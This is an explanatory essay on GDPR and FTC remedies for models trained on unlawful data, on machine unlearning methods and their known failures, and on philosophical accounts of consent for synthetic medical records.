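Whether users should mind that Facebook kept DeepFace depends on whether they objected to being recognized or to the model's training. If DeepFace retains nothing about individuals, people who only feared recognition got most of what they wanted. People who objected to the training got nothing, though they may be a much smaller group, because the version Facebook described in 2014 was trained on 4.4 million photos of about 4,000 people.

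### The EDPB's three scenarios

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considers what should happen after a developer trains a model on personal data without a valid legal basis.

If a model retains personal data and its developer also runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to justify the later use, the earlier breach will probably count against it. If a regulator orders the developer to erase the data, the developer can't keep processing that data inside the model.

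A company that runs another developer's model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB wants the company to consider where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach, and to check more thoroughly when the model poses more risk to the people in the training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law. A regulator can take that declaration into account, but it doesn't prove compliance.

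If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the EDPB concludes that the earlier breach should not affect later use. An operator that runs the model on new patients' data must still follow the GDPR for that data, but the unlawful training doesn't make that processing unlawful. So if the hospital trained its generator without a legal basis but used strong enough differential privacy to make it anonymous, the breach should not make it unlawful for a company to buy and use the generator.

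Italy has a stricter rule. Article 2-decies of its data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection law, and the EDPB notes that regulators may have to take such national rules into account. The rule would plausibly bar the use of a model that still contained patients' details, but it is harder to argue that a company running an anonymous model is using their data.

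### Does anonymising the model reward the breach?

In the third scenario, the EDPB says regulators can still act against the developer over both the training and the anonymisation. The measures it lists range from a fine to erasure of the dataset or the model itself. But the GDPR gives regulators the power to order the erasure of personal data, so a developer could argue that this power doesn't extend to an anonymous model.

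If the developer keeps the model, the penalty has to be large enough to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. *Position* (2026), a paper about infringement in AI training, argues that a company will rationally take data without permission if the expected penalty is lower than the cost of a licence. Suppose getting consent would cost a hospital €2 million, the regulator catches one offender in four, and the fine is €4 million. The expected fine is €1 million, so the breach saves €1 million on average. If the regulator also destroys a model worth €10 million, the expected loss rises to €3.5 million, which is more than the cost of getting consent.

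A €14 million fine would have the same effect without destroying anything. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so European regulators can often deter developers without ordering them to delete models. Whether they do depends on the size of the fines they impose. In the Korean case, Kakao Pay's fine came to about 10 US cents for each of the 40 million people affected.

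The argument for deletion is stronger in the United States, where the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. In its letter confirming the Everalbum order, the FTC urged Congress to change this. Deletion orders also work against companies that can't pay. Cambridge Analytica was in bankruptcy, so a fine would have meant little, but the order to destroy its algorithms also bound anyone who took over the business.

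A good reason to keep the third scenario where fines are adequate is that it gives a developer that has already broken the law an incentive to make its model safe. If regulators destroyed the model either way, the hospital would gain nothing by spending money to protect the woman with the rare disease.

### When deletion is disproportionate

The EDPB lists factors for regulators to weigh before choosing a measure: the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the measure's technical and financial feasibility, and the amount of personal data involved. Regulators can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. If the hospital had wrongly included charts from 40 patients who refused, it could replace the generator with one trained on the other 9,960 charts at little cost. Retraining a large language model because of a few unlawfully collected forum posts would be far more expensive,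 and deleting it would harm everyone who relied on it. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording covers both cases, so the outcome depends on when the agency chooses to use it.

Deletion is also a poor remedy for harm caused by using a model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticises regulators for extending deletion from models built with unlawful data to models that people use harmfully, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate. Rite Aid could have retrained its face recognition system on photos of consenting customers and still accused innocent shoppers. The FTC's temporary ban on the company's use of face recognition addressed that problem more directly.

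Courts and regulators have options between imposing a fine and destroying the model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which concerns copyright claims over models trained on other models' output, proposes remedies that include disabling only the affected parts of a modular model and banning a model for as long as it would have taken to develop lawfully. If writing to the patients and waiting for replies would have taken the hospital six months, it would lose the generator for six months. Such a ban fits if most patients would have agreed to the use of their data, but is too lenient if they would have refused. Another option is to remove only the unlawful data's influence, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes as a finer-grained alternative in principle, if the technique works.

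Regulators can help prevent unlawful training by acting before it starts. Ireland's regulator advises technology companies on products before they start processing data, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). But this is voluntary, so a company that plans to break the law can choose not to take part.

### How far an order reaches down the chain

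Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned a copy of its generator, giving it some extra training, and has distilled a smaller student model from it. It has also sold some synthetic records and kept others. The wording of the order strongly affects what the hospital would have to destroy.

| Derivative | Cambridge Analytica wording | Everalbum wording | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and fine-tuned copy | Destroy | Destroy | Erase if a regulator orders it and it is proportionate |
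| Student model | Destroy | Unclear if it learned only from the generator's output | The same, most clearly if it retains personal data |
| Synthetic records still at the hospital | Destroy | Probably keep, since they aren't a model | Erase on the same terms, if they are personal data |
| Synthetic records already sold | Name the buyers | No duty to recall them | Tell buyers about any erasure, if the records are personal data |

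Even the most broadly worded order binds only the company in the case and those acting with it. An independent buyer of the synthetic records could keep them unless the regulator also opened a case against the buyer. South Korea opened such a case against Alipay, but Alipay had received people's actual data. The models in all of these cases were trained directly on actual data, so the cases give little indication of how a regulator would treat a diagnostic tool trained only on synthetic records.

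If a company releases a model for anyone to download and later has to destroy it, the company can delete its own copy, but people who downloaded the model will still have theirs. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that it isn't known how the FTC would treat such a company.

Relying on a company to certify its own deletion is a weakness even when only one company is involved. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the survey data, yet Phillips found that other people or organisations still had it. The FTC's orders require sworn statements under penalty of perjury, which makes lying riskier but doesn't help find copies the company has lost track of. When it sells the records, the hospital could keep a list of buyers and contractually require them to delete the records, and anything trained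 on them, if a regulator finds the training unlawful.

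## Can a person withdraw after a model has been trained?

Regulators order companies to destroy models when the training broke the law, but most people who change their minds have no breach to complain about. Suppose the woman signed a form that clearly described the generator, the hospital followed the form, and two years later she wants to withdraw. Medical researchers have handled requests like hers for decades, and they have usually undone less than participants might expect.

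### What leaving a study has meant

In the United States, the Common Rule lets people leave a study at any time without penalty. Researchers must then stop examining them and collecting their records. But under 2010 guidance from HHS, researchers may keep the data they already have and continue analysing it, even if it identifies the person, as long as the approved plan covers the analysis. They may also choose to destroy the data at the person's request.

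In trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, researchers must keep the data already collected from a participant who withdraws, and the consent form cannot offer to remove it, according to *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, from the University of Utah's ethics board (IRB). Removing the data could make a drug look safer than it is. Suppose 100 people take a new drug, 15 have a serious side effect and 10 of those 15 leave the trial. If their data were removed, the rate would look like 5 in 90, or about 6%, instead of 15%.

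UK Biobank offers its volunteers three ways to withdraw. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to them but still collects their health records. Under "no further access", it stops collecting records, but researchers can use what it already has. Under "no further use", it destroys their samples and information. Since April 2026, the company that runs its research platform has enforced this by blocking researchers' access to shared files that contain the person's data until they accept an update, according to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*. The procedure covers files and a database, but not models that researchers have already trained.

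Our Future Health, another large British study, also destroys data and samples on request. But it can't remove someone from research that has already started, or from datasets it prepared for release before they left, according to its *How can I leave the programme?*. Older copies are also a problem, because many research groups still hold patient-level data from before 2024, when UK Biobank began to require scientists to work on its own platform, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

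Researchers can reasonably leave finished analyses unchanged when a participant withdraws. A published average reveals almost nothing about one participant, and if they recalculated it after every withdrawal, nobody could check the original result. A trained generator is harder to classify because, although it also comes from past work, the hospital keeps using it to make new records. If it holds something close to the woman's chart, keeping the generator is much like keeping the chart.

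### The right to erasure and its research exception

Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have her personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when she has withdrawn her consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data. If the hospital relied on public interest or legitimate interest instead, she would normally have to object successfully first.

The right to erasure has an exception for scientific research, which applies when erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In its draft guidelines on research, the EDPB says organisations should use this exception only in limited circumstances. Losing one participant's data rarely does much damage to a study of thousands, so researchers have a stronger case for refusing a request when a study has only a few participants and each person's data matters to the result.

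This works against the woman. A general study of 10,000 patients could easily do without her data, but in a study of her disease she may be one of three patients. She is also the patient a generator is most likely to expose. Under the separate right to object, the EDPB counts a rare disease in the person's favour, because the disease can identify them even in coded data. Her illness could therefore strengthen her objection while weakening her request for erasure. The exception would not help a hospital that built its generator only to sell it, since that isn't research.

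Lawyers disagree about whether erasure can require an organisation to retrain a model. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Some scholars think a person can demand full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, thinks an organisation may in principle refuse if retraining is very expensive. The CNIL also says that organisations generally can't identify a particular person inside a model, and could refuse a request for that reason. Grasshoff and colleagues think this second argument becomes a dangerous loophole if regulators read it too broadly. The hospital shouldn't be able to use that argument, because it still has the woman's chart and can test whether the generator reproduces it.

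Organisations don't always delete the personal data they should, even from ordinary databases. European regulators questioned 764 organisations and found that some were using ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data (EDPB, 2026).

### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest method is to delete the generator and train a new one on the other 9,999 charts. This removes everything the generator learned from the woman's chart, though not what it learned about her from her sister's. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for the EDPB, Shrishak (2025) considers retraining effective and practical for small models. The hospital could probably retrain its generator in hours or days. Meta needed about 7 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 70B, so it couldn't retrain for each person who asked. A developer also can't retrain unless it kept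 the rest of the training data.

To verify that a person's data has been erased, an auditor has to check evidence from the training process, such as the list of training records and the logs of the run. The weights alone provide very little proof because, as Shrishak points out, two models trained on completely different data can end up with similar weights.

A method called SISA makes retraining cheaper by planning for it. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The hospital would:

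1. split the 10,000 charts at random into ten "shards" of 1,000;
2. train a separate small model on each shard;
3. add each shard's charts in stages, or "slices", and save a copy of the model after each stage;
4. combine the ten models' answers, for example by a vote.

When the woman leaves, the hospital goes back to the copy of her shard's model that it saved before adding her slice, and retrains from there without her data. The other nine models were not trained on her chart. This takes at most a tenth of the work of a full retraining, but the saving shrinks as requests build up. If ten patients leave at once, their records will fall into about 6.5 shards on average, so the hospital has to retrain most of the models. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, who introduced SISA in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), made removal 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records but only 1.36 times faster on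 a large collection of images.

SISA also uses more storage, because the hospital must keep all the saved copies, and it can make the model less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, attribute the lower accuracy to each model training on only a small part of the data. This matters most for rare conditions. The three patients with the woman's disease would probably end up in three different shards, so only three of the ten models would have trained on a case of it, and on just one case each. The other seven could easily outvote them on a diagnosis.

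The hospital could also retrain on a schedule. If 100 patients a year withdraw, retraining every three months takes four runs instead of 100, and nobody waits longer than three months. Shrishak describes a version that adds differential privacy to protect people while they wait.

### Adjusting the model instead of retraining it

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a record. One common technique, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step by adjusting the weights to make the record less likely instead of more likely. The developer then usually trains the model a little more on the remaining data to repair the damage. This takes little computation, but it can harm other patients, because a generator that learns to avoid the woman's chart may also avoid the two other charts most like it.

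Developers often use membership inference to check whether a model has unlearned a person's record. They count the record as gone if an attacker can do no better than guessing whether it was in the training data. Shrishak calls this test unreliable because a well-built model may resist the attack before any unlearning. The attacks by Hayes and colleagues did only somewhat better than chance on language models trained once on their data. A test that could barely detect a record before unlearning can't show that unlearning removed it.

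Certified unlearning adds a mathematical guarantee. Let D be all the charts, D′ the charts without the woman's, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. This resembles the definition of differential privacy, with a small allowance δ for failure. But differential privacy protects every patient from the start, and this guarantee covers only those who ask to leave. If ε and δ are both zero, the adjusted model is statistically the same as one trained without her, which is exact unlearning.

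Developers typically get the guarantee by adding enough noise to the weights to hide whatever the adjustment missed. The proofs work best for simple models. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that many methods need assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy, and that a newer method that avoids most of those assumptions can lose noticeable accuracy as models get larger. An auditor would have to check the proof, its assumptions and the code.

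Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose preparing for withdrawals before training. The hospital would first make a protected copy of the charts, for instance by shuffling details such as age and postcode among groups of similar patients. It would train a base model on that copy, then train it further on the real charts before using it. When a patient withdrew, the hospital would return to the base model and repeat the further training without her chart. The researchers argue that this satisfies the law, because anonymised data is no longer personal. That may hold for most patients, but shuffling ages and postcodes leaves the diagnoses unchanged. The base model would still be trained on the woman's disease, which may be enough to identify her.

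### Why language models remember what developers tried to remove

Researchers who test unlearning on large language models often get the removed information back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined the effect of compressing an unlearned model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which people routinely do to run models on cheaper machines. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

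Compressing a model to four bits per weight can undo unlearning. Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, while four bits allow only 16 values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the nearest permitted value is 0.3 in both cases, the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave an attacker some of the removed facts, had the attacker train the model on them, and then tested the model on other removed facts that nobody could work out from the first set. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. If the hospital used such an unlearning method to remove 50 patients at once, someone who knew the details of 40 of them might be able to recover details of the other ten.

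Image models have the same weakness. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on keeping information out of models or removing it. In one of their own experiments, they used three approximate methods to remove a class of images from a classifier, then made small changes to its weights to see whether the knowledge came back. With two of the three methods, the classifier behaved very differently from one retrained without the images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a model still shows the information and whether it can easily relearn it.

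These failures matter a great deal if the hospital releases the model's weights, because outsiders can then compress the model or train it further, but they matter less if the model stays on the hospital's servers.

### One person's withdrawal can expose another

Most researchers test unlearning by removing records at random, but real people have reasons for requesting deletion. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies how those reasons change the outcome. In one hypothetical example, a company lets people question a model before it publishes the weights. Bob tries it, sees nothing about himself and doesn't ask for deletion. The company then processes other people's deletion requests and publishes the new model, which reveals Bob's personal information. He has no remedy because the weights are already public.

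Three of the hospital's patients have the same rare disease, so a buyer who sees it in a synthetic row can't tell which patient it came from. If two of them withdraw their data and the hospital retrains the generator, every trace of the disease will come from the woman who remains. Under the EDPB's leave-one-out comparison, a generator that had been anonymous could then become personal data about her, although her own record hasn't changed.

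Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured a similar effect in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference, retrained, and found that examples that had been safe became vulnerable. So the hospital would have to repeat its privacy tests on everyone whose data remained, even if it retrained perfectly.

SISA's guarantee can also fail because it assumes that deletion requests don't depend on earlier versions of the model. Patients who withdraw because the latest version revealed something about them violate that assumption. Cianfarani and Cohen describe earlier work that restores the guarantee with differential privacy.

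Coordinated withdrawals can do more damage than separate ones. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a dataset with two groups of roughly equal size, and a model that fails on a group only when all of that group's records have been deleted. In their example, people delete half as many records as the dataset is expected to contain. Those who know which group is smaller can delete a whole group three times in four. Those who can't see the whole dataset have to guess and succeed half the time, so the informed requesters cause 1.5 times as much error. A patients' association could have this effect unintentionally. If all three patients with the woman's disease withdrew together, the generator would stop producing records of the disease, and any diagnostic tool trained on its new records wouldn't learn to recognize it.

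### Removing data and preventing an output

Companies sometimes leave the model unchanged and use a software filter to block questions or answers that mention a protected person. A filter is inexpensive and works immediately, and testers can check it by asking for the information in many ways. But it removes nothing from the weights, people find ways around it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. It may also need a list of what to block, which means keeping some of the information that the person wanted erased. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure when everything else is disproportionate.

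*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, explains why removing the information a model took from particular training data is no substitute for stopping it from producing certain outputs, or vice versa. A filter can block outputs without removing the information. Retraining without the data removes the information, but the model can still produce similar output because it generalises from other data or because a user supplies the missing details in a question. The researchers add that controlling outputs doesn't control what people do with them.

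If the woman mainly fears that the generator will reveal her family history, retraining without her chart would still leave the version in her sister's chart. A filter that rejected rows with that combination of details might protect her better. If she instead objects to her data helping an insurer, the filter would not address her objection. Retraining would remove her contribution, but it would make little difference to the insurer because the hospital's figure for heart disease would stay at about 60%.

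### The withdrawal, from chart to clinic

Once the hospital has deleted her chart from its research files, what happens next depends on how far her information has travelled.

| Derivative | Retraining, in full or by shard | Approximate or certified unlearning | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Removes what came from her chart | Reduces it, with a proven limit only if certified | Leaves it in place and blocks some outputs |
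| Synthetic records at the hospital | Replace them with new ones | Replace them, but anything left in the generator can carry over | Can delete rows that resemble her chart |
| Synthetic records already sold | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Company's diagnostic tool | No effect unless the company retrains it on new records | The same | No effect |
| Past predictions about strangers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

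If the sold records are personal data, the GDPR requires the hospital to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Grasshoff and colleagues observe that organisations in these chains usually know only those one step away from them. The hospital can tell the company, but it may not know who bought the records from the company or which models they trained. Grasshoff and colleagues call these untraceable models "models in the dark".

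Even a cooperative buyer would struggle to comply. If the generator copied her chart, the buyer could delete that row. Otherwise no row is hers, and her influence is spread thinly across the file, so the hospital would have to send a new one.

Replacing the file could expose her, because a rare value can show whether one person's record was used, as it did in the census data that Yao and colleagues tested. If she was the only patient with her disease, a buyer who saw the disease in the first file but not the second could guess that someone with it had withdrawn. Waiting to combine her request with others would make the reason for the change less obvious, but the disease would still disappear. Differential privacy would limit what a buyer could learn by comparing the files, though each new version would weaken that protection.

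Keeping control of trained models and synthetic data is easier than recovering them. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers may share a trained model with outsiders only if it can't produce participant-level records, real or synthetic. UK Biobank treats sharing a model that can produce them as giving direct access to the data. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers who post synthetic data on public code sites to make it from summaries instead of individual records. UK LLC (2025), which links data from long-running British studies, doesn't let any AI model leave its secure system, because the weights might contain participants' data.

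The UK LLC rule prevents researchers from testing a model on another hospital's patients or using it in a clinic. But if the woman's hospital had kept its synthetic records in a system like that, it could have replaced all of them when she withdrew. If the hospital would rather sell the records, it should tell patients before they sign that withdrawing won't affect records it has already sold, much as Our Future Health does for datasets it has already prepared.

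## Which moral reasons still apply when the data has changed form?

A hospital that tells patients in advance that withdrawing won't affect records it has already sold has been honest with them, but it may still owe them something more. Whether it does depends on why anyone has duties about other people's data. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons. Some depend on whether the data is still held, some on the person having contributed it, and some on the effects of using it. A change in the data's form can therefore remove one reason and leave another in place.

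Four derivatives show the differences:

- The hospital's generator produces a near-copy of the chart of the woman with the rare disease.
- The hospital instead trains the generator with strong differential privacy, at ε = 0.1 for each patient's whole history, and sells the synthetic records.
- A clinic's tool predicts heart disease in a stranger who never gave the hospital any data.
- The woman once recorded two hours of speech for a study of her disease. A company tunes a model on the recordings, and it can now say anything in her voice.

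### Control and protection from harm

The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). On this view, the woman has a claim over the near-copy and the voice model because both contain information about her. The differentially private records contain almost no information about her, so she has almost nothing to control. The prediction is information about the stranger, so any right to control it is his.

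But wanting control over something doesn't create a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who refuses to wait in line for an organ. His decision may be fully autonomous, but it doesn't entitle him to the next organ. Similarly, the woman may sincerely want nobody to know that 60% of people with a certain blood marker develop heart disease, but the figure isn't about her in particular and other people need it.

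A simpler reason for requiring consent is that it protects people from harm. Patients usually judge their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more, so letting them refuse keeps them safer. This reason applies whenever using the data could harm someone, whatever form the data takes. The near-copy can harm the woman if someone recognises her in it. An insurer could also use the heart disease figure against her, but it could do the same to anyone, so that harm gives her no special claim as a contributor. Someone who thinks consent exists only to prevent harm has no good answer to the encyclopedia's question of why researchers should need it when nobody's health is at stake, as in experiments on stored tissue.

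A cloned voice can harm someone even if the company never had recordings of their voice. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement. She had turned the job down, and the advertisers then used a sound-alike whose voice listeners would recognise as hers.

### What she gave permission for

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, the philosophers Manson and O'Neill (2007) treat consent as a limited waiver of an obligation that others already have to the person consenting. Their chapter *Informational privacy and data protection* gives the example of a patient who waives the rule against invading their body so that a surgeon can operate. All the surgeon's other obligations remain. Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always better.

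If they are right, the hospital should first ask which obligation it would breach by making synthetic data without any consent from the woman, and only then ask whether she agreed. If its only obligation is confidentiality, training a generator on its own servers and releasing differentially private records breaches almost nothing, so she has almost nothing to waive. But if it promised to use her chart only for her care, the training breaks that promise, even if the finished records reveal nothing about anyone.

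The waiver account can't settle which obligations exist, so two people who accept it could still disagree about the differentially private records. It does help identify the wrong, which the hospital commits when it uses the patient's chart in a way she hadn't permitted. A clinic that later buys a diagnostic tool made her no promise, but a buyer who knows about the breach and profits from it is harder to excuse, as the Lacks estate argued about companies that sold HeLa cells.

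On this account the voice model is an easy case. By joining a speech study, the woman agreed to let researchers listen to her recordings and measure them, but not to let anyone use her voice to say things she had never said.

### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, which often doesn't require secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to describe her symptoms to a doctor, but not for the doctor to pass the same words to the patient's employer.

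Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, applies the theory to inferred information. The US retailer Target, for example, worked out from shopping records which customers were pregnant. Companies tend to reason that if they may hold the shopping records, they may hold whatever they can infer from them, so the loose rules for vitamin purchases end up covering pregnancy. Many people intuitively feel that the strict rules for pregnancy should cover vitamin purchases instead. Nissenbaum rejects both as general rules, because a valid statistical inference shows only that someone can learn a fact, and whether they should is a separate question about the new flow of information.

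She compares this with fertiliser. Nobody would defend making a bomb on the grounds that each ingredient is legal to buy. Judgments about a product can also change the rules for its ingredients. For example, in 2011 the US government proposed requiring people to register if they bought more than a certain amount of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs.

On Nissenbaum's approach, whether the confidentiality of the charts extends to synthetic records would depend on the harms and benefits to the people affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Selling differentially private records to rare-disease researchers serves the purposes of medicine. But selling them to an insurer for pricing policies could make patients less frank with their doctors, which would damage medicine even if nobody could learn anything about any individual patient.

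In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the theory would be dangerous in court. When a technology is too new to have its own norms, people applying the theory compare it to a similar older setting, as they did with search engines and public libraries. Diamantis predicts that companies would win most arguments about which comparison fits, even before a fair judge, because they have more money and go to court more often. The hospital's lawyers would say that synthetic records are like published health statistics, and a patient's lawyer would say they are like a leaked chart. Diamantis objects to using the theory as a legal test and doesn't defend a rival theory of privacy. His objection is weaker when an ethics board uses the theory, because the board can ask its own questions and doesn't have to choose between opposing sides.

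Nissenbaum concedes that it may be impossible to find an established norm for some new flows. She worries most about raw signals such as mouse clicks, which don't strike anyone as private until someone interprets them. Model weights may be similar, since hardly anyone has expectations about who should receive millions of numbers.

### Contributing to something you reject

Two other reasons depend only on contribution. One is fair return, the idea that people who help make something valuable should share in what it earns. The other is that people should not have to take part in projects they reject. Differential privacy doesn't affect either reason much, because the group's contribution remains.

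One objection to both is that a single record makes no difference. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion in profit from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and pays it all out at the same rate per token. A 500-token medical note would earn about three cents. That is a good argument against paying people individually, but it has little bearing on whether the company should keep the whole billion, because a levy or a fund could pay contributors as a group.

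The objection also threatens the woman's complaint about unwanted projects. If the insurer's model would have been the same without her chart, it is hard to see what the hospital has involved her in. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered a similar argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined 1,000 torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of every one of 1,000 victims. No torturer makes any victim noticeably worse off, but together they cause agony, and it would be absurd to say that none of them does wrong. Likewise, if the hospital could dismiss each refusal because one chart makes a negligible difference, it could dismiss all 10,000.

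The comparison is imperfect because Parfit's torturers act and the woman does nothing, so she isn't to blame for what the insurer charges. She objects that the hospital enlisted her, and the Havasupai donors who opposed research on their ancestors' migration had much the same complaint. The right not to be enlisted can't be absolute. Taxpayers help pay for wars they oppose, and most people accept this partly because taxpayers can vote. Patients usually have no vote on what a hospital does with its generator, so a hospital can answer them much better if it offers an opt-out or seats on a committee.

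Some contributions are large. The woman is one of three patients with her disease, so she supplies a third of what the generator learns about it. The voice model depends entirely on her, so it gives her a stronger claim to payment, and a stronger objection to the project, than the other three derivatives do.

### When other people's consent is enough

Suppose 10,000 people have the blood marker linked to heart disease, and 9,000 of them refuse to share their records. If the 1,000 who agree are typical, the hospital's estimate of the risk will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true figure of 60%. The hospital can then apply that estimate to everyone who refused.

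In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where data from the few people who agree to share it can be used to infer things about everyone else. Target, for example, learned which shopping habits go with pregnancy from the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same habits in everyone else's purchases. Refusing to share data achieves less as the people who agree become more representative of the population.

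In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) explains why stronger individual rights don't solve this. She starts from a real database of prisoners' tattoos, which the FBI shared with 19 companies and academic groups to develop tattoo recognition. She imagines that police photograph a prisoner called Adam, a company trains a system on the picture, and police use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right for Adam to refuse would probably protect Ben too. She then changes the story so that Adam, who now regrets having been in a gang, posts the photograph on a website for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping it will help identify other members. Nobody has wronged Adam, but Ben is no better off, because he is affected by what the data implies about him, regardless of whose photograph it was.

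The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff wants data protection to cover people in Ben's position. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), he says that someone violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting personal information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. He describes a "prediction gap" between knowing that smokers get cancer more often and betting that Alice, who smokes, will get it. He objects to the bet itself, so he doesn't think accuracy excuses it. He doesn't think anonymity excuses it either, because a company can train a predictive model on data that names nobody.

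In a blog post, *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists" because a strong privacy guarantee makes people more willing to share data, which companies then use to make predictions about everybody. He suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but he gives no evidence about its motives. He is right that the guarantee doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model. But this shows only that the guarantee is insufficient, not that it is an antagonist, because a law could require the guarantee and also regulate the predictions.

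Doctors routinely make uncertain predictions about individuals, and the stranger who walks into the clinic wants one. His visit wouldn't count as a violation under Mühlhoff's definition, since he knows about the prediction and has asked for it. Mühlhoff also acknowledges that bankers and doctors judged people by stereotypes long before AI, but he worries that a few powerful organisations can now do it automatically to millions of people.

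He concludes that anyone who consents to share data is deciding on behalf of others, and so shouldn't have the only say. But a person who refuses also decides on behalf of others. If the woman withholds her chart, the next patient with her disease may get a worse diagnosis. A shared interest in how organisations use data can therefore be a reason to share it as well as to withhold it, and individual consent represents that interest badly in both cases.

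### Textbooks, vetoes and a duty to take part

The drug side effects listed in medical textbooks come from trials involving thousands of patients. If a duty to contributors covered everything their data shaped, any of those patients could demand changes to the textbooks. Nobody thinks they can, because general knowledge belongs to no one. Any defensible duty must therefore exclude such knowledge.

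This also helps to explain how the company differs from the doctor who treated the woman and learned from her case. The difference has mostly to do with what she could expect. Patients know that doctors learn from them, but few have heard of a generator, though the hospital can change that by telling them. The difference can't be the sale or the scale, because publishers sell textbooks to thousands of readers. But anyone can use a fact from a textbook, while the company can keep its model to itself. That further difference supports a claim to some of the proceeds better than a claim to control.

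Some philosophers go further and argue that patients ought to contribute to research. In *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005), John Harris argued that people should help prevent serious harm when the burden on them is small, and that it is unfair to benefit from research while leaving the work to others. In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), G. Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer argued that medical knowledge is a public good, so people should take part unless they have a good reason not to. Both arguments are more persuasive for records than for drug trials, because sharing a record takes no time and carries no physical risk.

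*Informed consent and registry-based research* sets out a related case for using health data without asking people. The argument is that using truly non-identifiable data harms nobody's privacy, that genuine health research doesn't otherwise harm people or infringe their rights, that everyone has an interest in such research, and that requiring explicit consent would make it impossible.

These arguments give little support to a hospital that wants to sell synthetic records. They cover genuine research, and an insurer's pricing isn't research. The public good argument also weakens if the buyer keeps what it learns secret. The claim that requiring consent would make research impossible is doubtful where one round of 10,000 letters would be enough to ask for it. And a duty to contribute doesn't entitle others to take the contribution, just as a duty to give to charity doesn't entitle a charity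 to take money from anyone's bank account. The arguments do show that "it's my data" is a poor reason, on its own, for refusing to help other patients when you would lose nothing by helping.

Requiring consent gives a single non-expert a veto over any number of experts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. When a patient refuses surgery, the veto is easy to defend because she bears most of the consequences. If a patient could have every synthetic record made from her data destroyed, the loss would fall on other patients with her disease. She should be able to insist that the hospital remove a synthetic record that nearly copies her own, because it exposes her. Her case for recalling records made with differential privacy, which limits what they reveal about her, is much weaker, unless the hospital broke a promise by making them.

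### Can synthetic data ever be ethical?

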